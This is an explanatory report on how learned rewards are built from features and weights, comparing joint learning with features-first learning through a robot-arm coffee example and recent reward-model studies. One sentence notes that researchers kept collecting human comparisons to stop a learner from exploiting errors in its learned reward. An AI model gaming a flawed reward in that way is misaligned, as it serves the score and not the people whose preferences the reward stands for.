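# Learning features and rewards together, or aligning the features first

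## What a learned reward is built from

Reward learning methods infer what people want from how they act or what they choose, and produce a function that scores behavior. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. A designer usually specifies the reward. This is easy in a board game, where winning is the reward, but most tasks people give machines have no built-in score.

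Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays off the curb and away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, avoids changing lanes too often, "and so on". Both could drive, but neither believed he could write a reward that balanced these correctly. Designers usually adjusted a reward by hand until it produced the right behavior. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still describe trial and error as the common practice, even among experts.

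The rest of this report uses a smaller example, in which a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. A person may care how high the mug travels above the table (a dropped mug breaks), how far it stays from the laptop, and how much it tilts. Versions of this task recur throughout the research. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had people push on a real arm that carried a cup too high, at a bad angle, or straight over a laptop.

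### Features and weights

A feature is a function that measures one aspect of a situation, such as the distance of the mug from the laptop. The whole set of features through which a learner sees a situation is its representation, written φ. The simplest reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁ × height + w₂ × laptop distance + w₃ × tilt

Here s is the situation at one moment and w is the list of weights. The reward R of a whole movement is the sum of r over its moments. Suppose path A goes over the laptop, and path B goes around it but tilts the cup slightly. Their feature totals, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are (0.2, 0.1, 0) for A and (0.2, 0.8, 0.1) for B. For a person whose weights are −1, 3 and −4, path A has a reward of 0.1 and path B has a reward of 1.8. For someone who cares little about the laptop and whose second weight is 0.5 instead,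 the two rewards are almost equal.

A weighted sum of features can represent a nonlinear reward because the features can be nonlinear. If distance from the laptop stops mattering beyond half a meter, the feature can level off there. Larger systems are also split into features and a way of combining them, with a neural network that computes φ and a small final part, the reward head, that combines the features into one score. The features and the head together are called the reward model.

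So a learned reward has two unknowns. The features, φ, define what can matter at all, and the weights, w, set how much each feature counts and in which direction. People who share φ can still want very different things. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) simulated people who judged a mug handover by five features and gave each a weight of plus one, minus one or zero. This yields 242 distinct preferences, excluding the combination in which every weight is zero.

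### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

One source of evidence is a demonstration, in which the person takes hold of the arm and moves the mug the way it should go. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain such behavior, but the answer is not unique. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) begins by characterizing all the rewards under which a given way of acting is optimal. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every behavior equally good.

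Most current methods narrow the set with a model of the person. They assume that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of a demonstration rises exponentially with its reward:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(R(demonstration))

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a short loop for fitting w once φ is known. The learner generates movements that score well under its current weights, compares their average feature totals with those of the demonstrations, and adjusts each weight to reduce the difference. If the person carries the mug lower than the robot would, the weight on height falls. The loop stops when the totals match. Abbeel and Ng had already shown that when the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, two ways of acting with the same expected feature totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights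 are. The robot can therefore perform as well as the expert without finding the true w.

Some behavior is hard to demonstrate and easy to judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn such answers into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests:

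P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each option a 50 percent chance. For the two mug paths above, the difference is 1.7, so the first person should choose the detour about 85 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Human raters sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random. Developers of language models fit the same formula to pairs of chosen and rejected answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the standard way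 to build a reward model.

When the features are known, a person's preference for B over A means that w·(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) is probably positive, where w is the vector of feature weights and Φ gives a path's feature totals. Shi and Knox treat the answers as free of error and picture each one as a flat cut through the space of possible weights that rules out everything on one side. Doubling every weight changes no ranking, so only the direction of w has to be found, which leaves little to search when there are few features. (Under Bradley–Terry, the length of w does have a meaning, because longer weights describe a person who chooses more consistently.) If φ is also unknown, there is no fixed space of weights to cut.

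### Why designers wrote features by hand, and why the lists ran out

For years designers avoided that difficulty by writing φ themselves. A finite list of sensible features narrows the possible rewards enough that a few demonstrations or pushes can determine the weights. In their first user study, Losey and colleagues gave the robot arm two features, one for the length of its path and one suited to the task, which left a single weight to learn. Ten participants then corrected the arm by pushing it. They needed significantly less force and less time when the arm updated its weight during the movement than when it yielded to the push and then went back to its plan. This is good evidence that weights are easy to learn once somebody has picked the right feature, as the experimenters had done here.

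The lists of features could grow long. For tasks such as moving a mug, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) used 27 numbers to describe the arm's configuration over a movement, another nine for each third of the movement to describe the object's orientation and motion, and 20 more for the object's relation to its surroundings. Each one required an engineer's judgment. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues note that defining even one good feature can take a lot of trial and error, and that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in a real task. For example, a household robot will encounter possessions and habits that its designer never saw.

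A missing feature can also mislead the learner about the features it does have, because it must use those to explain all the feedback. If we remove laptop distance from φ in the mug example, the two paths have equal heights and differ only in that B tilts the cup a little. When a person picks B to protect the laptop, the learner infers that they like tilted cups. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a robot arm that has no feature for distance from people. A woman pushes the arm to keep it farther from her body, but the push also happens to change the arm's distance from the table, and the robot learns to move closer to the table.

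Keeping a probability for every possible w does not solve this problem. As Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, such methods weigh the candidate rewards against one another and never check whether any of them fits. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also weakens if the features cannot express part of the true reward, because the robot may then fall short of the expert by an amount that grows with the size of that part.

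### The two strategies

If people cannot write φ down completely, a machine has to learn at least some of it. Let D be feedback about the reward (demonstrations of the task or choices between behaviors) and D_φ be information about the features themselves.

- Joint learning chooses φ and w together, so as to make D as probable as possible.
- Features-first learning chooses φ to fit D_φ, and only then, with φ in place, chooses w to make D as probable as possible.

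In joint learning, a neural network takes in raw observations and forms the features it needs as it learns the reward, so nobody has to name them. Deep inverse reinforcement learning does this with demonstrations, and Christiano and colleagues did it with comparisons. Feedback about the reward, however, bears only indirectly on the features. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues observe that one demonstration of a mug going around a laptop fits equally well with a person who wants to protect the laptop, one who happens to keep cups upright, or one who enjoys curved paths. A network that learns to reward the curve has found a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. More varied demonstrations would expose the error, but people have to supply them.

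In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) argue for aligning the features first. They say that demonstrations are meant to teach a robot how to do a task, so they teach what matters only indirectly. They think it is better to ask people about the features directly and reuse the answers across many tasks. An obvious worry is that a person teaching features can also forget one, so the original problem could return.

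The strategies differ in the order of learning and in the kind of question people answer. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses both kinds. For a reward question, a person sees two situations and chooses the one they prefer. For a feature question, the person again sees two situations, but chooses the one in which the robot better respects a single named feature, such as distance from the laptop. By that measure, an empty mug near the laptop is better than a full one. Both sets of answers go through the same Bradley–Terry formula, with the value of the single feature replacing the total reward for feature questions. But a feature answer concerns only the named feature, so an answer about laptop distance cannot be about tilt. Other feature questions don't ask for a comparison. In a feature trace, for instance, a person guides the robot's arm from a place where the feature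 is strong to one where it is weak.

A method can learn features first without asking people about them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) first trains a network to compute φ from recorded movements pooled across all users, then freezes it and fits separate reward heads to the preference labels of different groups of users. As the paper acknowledges, unlabeled movements carry no explicit instruction about which features to preserve. Other methods collect human input specifically about features but don't strictly learn them first. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) frames the general problem as estimating features and weights jointly, then alternates between the two. Spoken corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" change the features, and demonstrations set the weights. When experiments compare "features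 first" with "all at once", it helps to check whether they vary the order of learning or the human input about features, since the benefit may come from either.

### Measuring whether features match

Features-first learning aims at a φ that matches the person's own, and that calls for a definition of matching. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a survey of more than 100 papers on robot learning. Write φ_H for the features through which the person sees the task and φ_R for the robot's. The alignment ψ between them is

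ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

and the best representation for the robot is the φ_R that makes ψ largest.

The sum is over every possible sequence of situations, s. The robot and the person observe s differently; o_R might consist of joint angles and camera images, while o_H is what the person sees and hears. F is a table of weights for estimating each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The expression between the double bars is the difference between those estimates and the person's actual features. Squaring gives large differences more weight, and "min" means using the F that gives the smallest total. In the last term, dim(φ_R) is the number of robot features, and λ is a constant the designer chooses to set the penalty for each additional feature. Both terms have a minus sign, so a higher ψ means better alignment.

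Suppose the person's features are height, laptop distance and tilt. A robot that measures height plus distance, height minus distance, and tilt is perfectly aligned apart from the fixed penalty for three features, since adding and subtracting recovers the originals. Its features need not be the ones a person would name. A robot that measures only height and tilt cannot in general reconstruct laptop distance, which increases the error term. A robot that measures all three of the person's features and the color of the wall recovers everything but incurs an additional penalty of λ. A robot that works on raw camera images may have all the information, but it incurs a penalty for an enormous number of dimensions, and no weighted sum of pixels is likely to give the tilt of a cup.

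The formula condenses four desiderata:

1. The representation should capture every aspect of the task that matters to the person, so that the true reward is expressible in it.
2. It should leave out aspects that do not matter, because these invite spurious correlations.
3. Learning it should take as little human time and effort as possible, which requires that the person's features be easy to recover.
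4. People should be able to interpret it and get explanations from it.

The error term represents the first requirement, the penalty on dimension the second, and the restriction to a linear F the third. An arbitrarily complicated conversion might recover the person's features from almost anything, but learning it would take very many labels. Interpretability has no term of its own. Bobu, Peng and colleagues argue that it takes little extra work once the conversion is known, because the robot can then display situations labeled with its estimate of the person's features.

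Linearity also connects the measure to w. If Fᵀφ_R equals φ_H, then a person's reward w·φ_H equals (Fw)·φ_R, a weighted sum of the robot's features. A linear reward head can therefore represent that person's reward, leaving only a short list of weights to learn.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues offer no practical way to maximize ψ. No experiment can cover every situation, and φ_H is in a person's head. The penalty also counts features without regard to which ones are irrelevant, so it is the same for wall color as for tilt. But the measure applies to any φ, however the learner got it. A network trained only on comparisons may be well aligned, and features carefully taught one at a time will score badly if laptop distance is missing.

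## Learning features and reward from the same feedback

A joint learner has to build φ from raw observations, such as the arm's joint angles and the positions of the mug and laptop, or the words of an answer. Its only information about which features to build is feedback about the reward.

### From raw input to one score

With comparisons, training repeats five steps:

1. The network passes the observations from path A through a stack of layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers it receives and bends each sum with a simple nonlinear function. The outputs of the last of these layers are the features, φ. What they measure depends on the parameters inside the layers, written θ.
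2. The reward head multiplies the features by w and adds up the results. Summed over the path, this gives R(A).
3. The same network scores path B.
4. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into p, the predicted probability of the choice the person actually made. The loss is −log p, which is close to zero if the network was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong.
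5. The backpropagation algorithm works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, from the reward head back to the first layer. Every parameter in w and θ then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Reward models for language models have the same structure. Developers typically take an existing language model and replace its last layer with a linear one that maps the model's internal state at the end of an answer to a single number (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WorldPM*). That internal state is φ, and the new layer is the reward head.

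### What the gradient strengthens

Suppose a person chose path B over path A. Let ΔΦᵢ be the total of feature i on B minus its total on A. The fifth step then changes the parameters in proportion to

change in wᵢ ∝ (1 − p) × ΔΦᵢ

change in θ ∝ (1 − p) × Σᵢ wᵢ × ∂ΔΦᵢ/∂θ

In the first line, a feature gains weight if it was higher on the chosen path. The second line changes the features themselves. Those with positive weights shift toward higher values on the chosen path and lower values on the rejected one, and those with negative weights shift the other way. The factor 1 − p measures how far the prediction fell short, so choices the network already predicts well cause very little change.

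Neither line includes the person's reasons. Suppose two features have begun to form, distance from the laptop and curvature of the path, each with a weight of 0.1. The detour B is 0.7 higher than A on distance and 0.9 higher on curvature. The network gives B a 54 percent chance, so 1 − p is 0.46. With a step size of one, the weight on distance rises to 0.42 and the weight on curvature to 0.51. Curvature gains more weight because the two paths differ more in curvature, even though the person cared only about the laptop.

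The effect compounds because curvature now has the larger weight, so the second line pushes the network harder to measure curvature well. If curvature predicts every choice in the data, p approaches 1 and all the updates shrink, leaving the measure of laptop distance only partly learned.

The same factor, 1 − p, can also correct the mistake. Suppose people sometimes prefer a straight path that stays far from the laptop to a curved one that crosses it. A network that relies on curvature gets these comparisons badly wrong, so 1 − p is close to 1, and each one counts for more in training than many comparisons the network already predicts correctly.

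### From constructed features to deep networks

The first methods that learned features from demonstrations still needed handwritten components. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) joined simple features into compounds with a logical "and". Choi and Kim (2013) inferred compounds and weights in a single Bayesian calculation. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that the 2010 method still needed an engineer to write the components, and that it worked well for a discrete set of situations but did not suit continuous movement.

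Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a neural network in place of the compounds. The earlier loop for fitting weights to demonstrations compared feature totals. Their method compares visits to situations instead:

change in θ ∝ Σ_s (expert's visits to s − learner's expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

If the expert visits a place more often than a learner acting on the current reward would, the method raises the reward there, and backpropagation uses that correction to update the features. With a single linear layer, the method reduces to the older one.

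They tested it on small grid worlds with simulated demonstrations, in which 30 percent of the actions were random. In one world every cell was red or blue, and a cell was good if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighborhood were blue, bad if exactly five were, and neutral otherwise. A single cell's color is a weak predictor of the reward, and logical compounds would need 512 rules, one for each possible neighborhood. The network learned the pattern, while the method of Choi and Kim and a linear reward did poorly.

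Wulfmeier and colleagues also replaced the ready-made features with just the object or color in each cell, and used a deeper network. With more demonstrations, it approached the performance reached with the ideal features. It could not have done better, because the true reward was calculated from those features. They argue that learning the features should help more in real tasks, where an engineer who reduces camera images to a few features discards information that may matter, but the toy worlds could not test this.

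*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) applied the approach to physical robots, including one that learned to place a dish gently in a rack. A network computed a cost (the negative of a reward) directly from the robot's state. Each update lowered the cost of the demonstrated movements and raised the cost of movements the robot had tried itself, especially those with a low current cost. The robot's controller improved alongside the cost, so comparing its attempts with the demonstrations remained informative.

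Finn and colleagues acknowledge that, without handwritten features to narrow the choice of cost functions, they needed stronger regularization, meaning extra terms in the loss that favor some functions over others. When a task is too complex for a few demonstrations to yield a generally valid cost, they suggest keeping the trained controller. A learned cost can therefore be good enough to train one behavior but wrong in other situations.

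Christiano and colleagues did the same for comparisons a year later. Earlier systems had assumed that the reward was linear in handwritten features, and had worked in worlds with at most four degrees of freedom. Theirs learned simulated robot tasks with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games from the last four frames. Each robot task took 700 human comparisons, at three to five seconds per answer. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula. People kept comparing new behavior throughout training, partly to stop the learner from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

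### One representation, many reward heads

A joint learner can also draw on feedback from several tasks or several people. Each task k gets its own reward head, w_k, and all the heads read the same φ. The loss is the sum of the separate losses:

L(θ, w₁, …, w_K) = L₁(θ, w₁) + … + L_K(θ, w_K)

Feedback on task k changes w_k and the shared parameters θ but leaves the other heads alone. The updates to θ from all tasks add up, so a feature that helps with many tasks grows faster than one that helps with a single task. If a household teaches its robot to carry coffee past a laptop, water plants near a router and wipe a desk around a phone, distance from electronics helps with all three tasks, while curved paths may help only with the coffee. A later task can reuse φ and needs only a new head. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists two Bayesian methods from 2012 that already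 learned several rewards at once.

Separate heads also help when people disagree. Suppose one person wants the mug far from the laptop and another wants it close. Their weights on distance have opposite signs, but so do their choices, and the two minus signs cancel in the formula for θ. Both people's answers therefore train the network to measure distance. If their answers go to a single head, their updates to its distance weight roughly cancel, leaving the weight near zero, and the network hardly learns the feature. It mainly learns features that still predict the pooled answers, such as curvature.

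Sharing across tasks does not correct a confusion that is present in all of them. If people always demonstrate with the same sweeping arm movement, the network is likely to learn the sweep as part of what they want.

### The case for learning everything at once

The strongest argument for joint learning is that nobody has to know in advance what matters. People can recognize a good backflip or a helpful answer without being able to say what makes it good. A joint learner can discover features that no one has a word for, and it fits its features to the decisions they have to support. In the grid world with four blue neighbors, for example, a list of cell colors is complete, but a linear reward on that list fails.

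Learning features and reward together also uses feedback that people already give. Website visitors vote on answers and chatbot users pick the better of two replies, whereas somebody has to organize and pay for lessons about individual features. With enough feedback about the reward, counterexamples to any false pattern will appear, and a large enough network can fit them. On this view, spurious correlations result from too little data or too small a model.

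Wang and colleagues take the argument furthest, writing that networks will understand human preferences only when people "stop teaching them through conscious labeling" and let them learn from natural choices. They test this claim experimentally on a large scale.

### Fifteen million votes

Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured the loss on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources.

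The effect of more data depended on the kind of test. On three test sets with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent replies that miss the question, models of every size kept improving with more data. On six sets covering code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, the smallest model did not generalize at all, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all six. On three sets of more subjective judgments, from chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4, more data did not help at any size.

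Spurious features also formed and then weakened during training. Voters slightly favor longer answers and answers with more formatting, and early on, the models' predictions followed length and formatting more closely than the votes did. Almost from the start, a model was right 82 percent of the time when the better answer was longer, but only 57 percent of the time when it was shorter. As training continued, accuracy on the first group held steady, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. This is the expected effect of the gradient, since the second group consists of counterexamples that a network relying on length keeps getting wrong. Logarithmic growth is slow, however, because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data by the same factor.

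Scores on subjective tests may have stagnated partly because of the tests themselves. Wang and colleagues found that the chatbot users and GPT-4 rewarded style, so a model lost points once it stopped rewarding style. After they corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model overtook the 7-billion one on two of the three sets, but more training data still did not help. They conclude that, for subjective questions, better annotation and better models of preference matter more than further scaling. This conclusion fits poorly with their advice to stop labeling consciously.

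Features learned from abundant feedback can also be reused, and they help most where feedback on the new task is scarce. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three other preference datasets, starting either from the plain language model or from the same model already trained on the votes. With the 72-billion-parameter model and a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons, training on the votes first raised accuracy on one set of coding problems from 70.5 to 78.8 percent and on chatbot users' preferences from 64.8 to 66.7 percent. With about 800,000 comparisons, the coding score rose only from 82.3 to 82.4 percent, and several other scores fell slightly. Both versions began with the same language model, so the difference comes from the votes and not from the original training on text.

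Choosing StackExchange was already a form of curation, though, so the votes were not a random sample of public opinion. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange scored 84.4 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while models trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit and Quora scored 77.0 and 69.0 percent, respectively.

### What curation added

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied data curation in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using only the Bradley–Terry loss. Their best standard model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

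The gain was largest in the hard setting of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the correct answer is written in a plainer style than the incorrect one. The earlier model's accuracy fell from 80.0 percent with matched styles to 54.0 percent in the hard setting, close to guessing. The new model's accuracy fell only from 95.0 to 86.5 percent. Joint learning can evidently produce a reward that resists the influence of style, a well-known spurious feature, even when no one gives the network a feature called "correctness".

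Curation mattered as well as quantity. In an experiment with an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement, while a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the older 70-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 20 annotators began the curation, working for roughly nine months, and language models then extended their judgments to millions more pairs.

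What the annotators saw made a difference too. Liu and colleagues started with a model that averaged 71.0 and added data that people had checked in different ways:

| What annotators worked with | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the request, including the qualities a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, other language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 |

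Language models wrote the notes, which described what a good answer to each request should be like and so contained information about features. The network never received this information as a separate signal and still learned φ and w together from ordinary preferences, but the annotators had a description of what mattered before they chose. The success of Skywork-Reward-V2 is therefore evidence both for joint training and for making features explicit to annotators.

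Liu and colleagues informally observed that their models tended to pick up on text format when they mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, which fits the earlier argument about disagreement. They also worry that preference data record which answer won but not which difference between the answers decided it, so it is unclear what a reward model learns from them.

The starting model also affects the scores. On the same 26 million pairs, a model built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3, 6.5 points below the one built on Llama-3.1-8B. The two language models differ in many ways, so the gap does not isolate the quality of their features, but it shows how much the scores depend on pretraining, the earlier training on large amounts of text. Reward models for language seldom learn φ from scratch. They start with a representation from pretraining, and training on comparisons adjusts it. In 2015,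 Wulfmeier and colleagues had similarly suggested pretraining a network on unlabeled data so that it would need fewer demonstrations.

### Training the reasoning along with the reward

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, July 2026) extends joint learning to text that the model writes before it scores. Its method, LatentRM, has two parts, both built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A generator reads a request and its candidate answers, writes criteria and evaluates each answer. A scorer then reads all of this text, including the evaluations, and gives each answer a number.

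The scorer learns by the gradient described above, extended from pairs to longer rankings. The generator needs a different method because backpropagation cannot pass through a choice of words. The generator writes eight evaluations for each request, and training makes an evaluation more likely if it led the scorer to give the correct ranking a higher probability than the other evaluations did on average. Training therefore strengthens the text as it would a feature in a network, according to how well it helps predict the label.

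Lee and colleagues trained on 43,201 requests covering general conversation, mathematics, science and code, safety, and misleading answers. Beforehand they had discarded 40 percent of their data, namely the examples that small networks could predict best from simple measurements of the text, on the theory that these carry spurious patterns. They then tested the model on two benchmarks from outside the training data, RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, whose questions have checkable answers. All the models in the comparison used the same language model:

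| Model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Written evaluation, no preference training | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Written evaluation, trained to rank in words | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Generator and scorer with separate objectives | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 72.1 |

LatentRM gains about seven points over the model that only scores. Most of that gain comes from adding a written evaluation, since the version with separate objectives gains nearly as much. Training the two parts toward a single objective adds 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small could be chance.

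Pretraining again accounts for much of the performance. The language model without any preference training beat the trained scorer on both benchmarks, though the comparison was uneven because the language model could reason in writing and see the candidate answers side by side, while the scorer judged them one at a time. On new examples from the training sources, the scorer ranked answers much better than the language model did. Comparisons had taught the scorer features that suited those sources but transferred less well to the benchmarks.

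The written evaluations only partly reveal which features LatentRM uses. The generator also writes a score for each answer, and when those scores were wrong, the scorer often still ranked the answers correctly. Lee and colleagues suggest that joint training rewards the generator for text that informs the scorer, whether or not the scores it states are correct. The evaluations give their criteria in plain language, but how much those criteria count depends on features the scorer learned from the same labels.

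## How much feedback each strategy needs in theory

A learner that starts from raw observations has three things to find out, and they differ greatly in cost:

- selection: which of the features it already has matter to the person
- construction: how to compute features it does not have yet
- weighing: how much each feature counts, and in which direction

Joint learning uses feedback about the reward to construct features, select the ones that matter, and weigh them. Features-first learning constructs features using information about the features themselves, then uses feedback about the reward to weigh them. Weighing usually handles selection too, since a feature that doesn't matter ends up with a weight near zero. Different rewards can produce exactly the same feedback, and neither strategy can tell such rewards apart, however much feedback it gets.

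### Rewards that fit the same feedback

Suppose a learner adds a bonus to the reward for every centimeter the mug moves toward its shelf, and subtracts the same amount for every centimeter it moves away. Every path from the table to the shelf collects the same total bonus, so the ranking of the paths does not change. Comparing whole paths therefore cannot reveal whether the bonus is part of what the person wants. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping.

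Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom demonstrations leave. Take a noisily rational person who can be in n situations and has k actions in each. A reward assigns a number to every combination, nk in all. Watching the person forever reveals the probability of every action, but the probabilities in each situation add up to one, so this yields only n(k − 1) independent numbers. With 1,000 positions and six moves, demonstrations settle 5,000 of the 6,000 numbers. Any choice of the other 1,000, written as a function v, gives exactly one reward that explains the behavior:

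r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and P(s′|s, a) is the chance that s′ comes next. The constant λ sets how noisy the choices are, and γ, which is less than one, discounts later rewards. The function v gives the long-run value of being in each situation. A person may choose an action because it is good in itself or because it leads somewhere good, and the demonstrations look the same in both cases. Cao and colleagues also proved that if the same reward guides behavior in a second environment, where actions have sufficiently different consequences, the two sets of demonstrations together determine the reward up to a constant, which affects no decision.

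*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous situations and actions. The remaining ambiguity is potential shaping plus arbitrary changes to the reward in places the demonstrator never goes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one representative from the rewards that remain possible and bounds the error in estimating it from limited data.

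Comparisons can do better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that comparisons of whole paths leave some potential shaping undetected, but comparisons of fragments of every length, down to a single step, determine the reward of everything that can happen. The proof assumes unlimited data and people who make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, because the learner works out the size of a reward difference from how often people choose each option. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, since their choices would show only how the options rank.

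Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds of feedback are good enough to find the best behavior in the environment where the learning took place. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes, because a reward that may depend on where an action leads can fit the old data perfectly and still take any value for actions whose consequences are now different.

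A short list of known features removes much of this freedom. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of height, laptop distance and tilt, it can't include the shelf bonus, because no such sum measures progress toward the shelf. A network that builds its own features could easily include the bonus.

### Features that move together

The results so far assume that the data eventually cover everything that can happen. Suppose instead that the arm has to turn its wrist to get around the laptop, so paths that stay farther away nearly always tilt the cup more. For each comparison, take the difference between the two paths in laptop distance and the difference in tilt, and rescale both to the same spread. If the correlation between these differences is ρ, then after n comparisons the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to

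1 / (n(1 − ρ²))

This is the standard formula for linear regression, and it approximates the Bradley–Terry model well as long as few of the choices are nearly certain. At a correlation of 0.95, 1 − 0.95² is 0.0975, so the variance is about ten times what it would be for uncorrelated features. The learner therefore needs about ten times as many comparisons to estimate each weight as precisely.

| Correlation | Comparisons needed, relative to unrelated features |
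|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 |
| 1 | No number is enough |

Suppose the correlation is 1 and a person's weights on the rescaled features are 3 for distance and −4 for tilt. Every comparison then depends only on the sum of the weights, −1. Weights of 0 and −1 predict the same choices, and so do weights of −1 and 0, which describe someone who prefers the robot to carry coffee above the laptop. If the robot later gets a better wrist and can make the detour with the cup level, each unit of the detour's extra distance is worth 3, 0 and −1 under the three sets of weights.

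*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* includes a case like this. In one stage of its tests, a phone overlaps the laptop, and a robot with a feature only for the laptop keeps the coffee away from both, so the user sees nothing to correct. In the next stage the laptop is gone, and none of the robot's features makes it keep the coffee away from the phone. The paper doesn't prove a bound on how much feedback is required, so its evidence for separating features from weights is experimental.

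A learner that knows its features can look for comparisons that break the correlation. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) suggest asking about the pairs whose feature differences the earlier data cover worst. In the mug example, suppose the learner already has 1,000 comparisons at a correlation of 0.95. Adding 100 comparisons in which only the tilt differs, by one standard deviation, cuts the variance of both weights roughly in half. Doing as well with the original kind of comparison would take about 1,000 more. But the learner has to be able to measure tilt to pick those pairs, which is hard for a joint learner whose φ still blends tilt with distance.

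Asking about features does not solve the problem by itself. If a person judges which of two paths stays farther from the laptop, but the arm always tilts the cup when it detours around the laptop, a network can fit the answers by measuring tilt instead of distance. Someone also has to create situations in which distance and tilt vary independently, for instance by guiding the arm away from the laptop while keeping the cup level.

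### Why a long list of candidates costs little

Information theory suggests that finding the few features that matter among many could take relatively little feedback. In the 2016 manipulation work, 27 numbers described the arm's configuration. Suppose that only three of them matter to a person. There are 2,925 ways to choose three from 27, so identifying the right three takes log₂ 2,925, or about 11.5, bits of information. An error-free answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit, so 12 well-chosen questions could be enough. If each answer is right only 85 percent of the time, it supplies at most 0.39 bits, and the minimum rises to about 30 questions.

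Lengthening the list hardly changes this, since picking three features out of 1,000 takes about 27 bits. These figures are lower limits, reached only when each question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. They also assume that no candidate closely matches another. If one does, the previous problem returns.

Constructing an unknown feature can take much more information. In the red-and-blue grid world of Wulfmeier and colleagues, a feature that answers yes or no for each of the 512 possible neighborhoods could be any of 2⁵¹² functions, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 512 bits. With neighborhoods of 20 cells instead of nine, it takes more than a million. Networks are more likely to learn some functions than others, and a regular pattern such as "exactly four blue" takes far less information to specify than an arbitrary one. Still, the amount needed depends on how many functions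 the learner has to tell apart, and raw camera images allow an enormous number.

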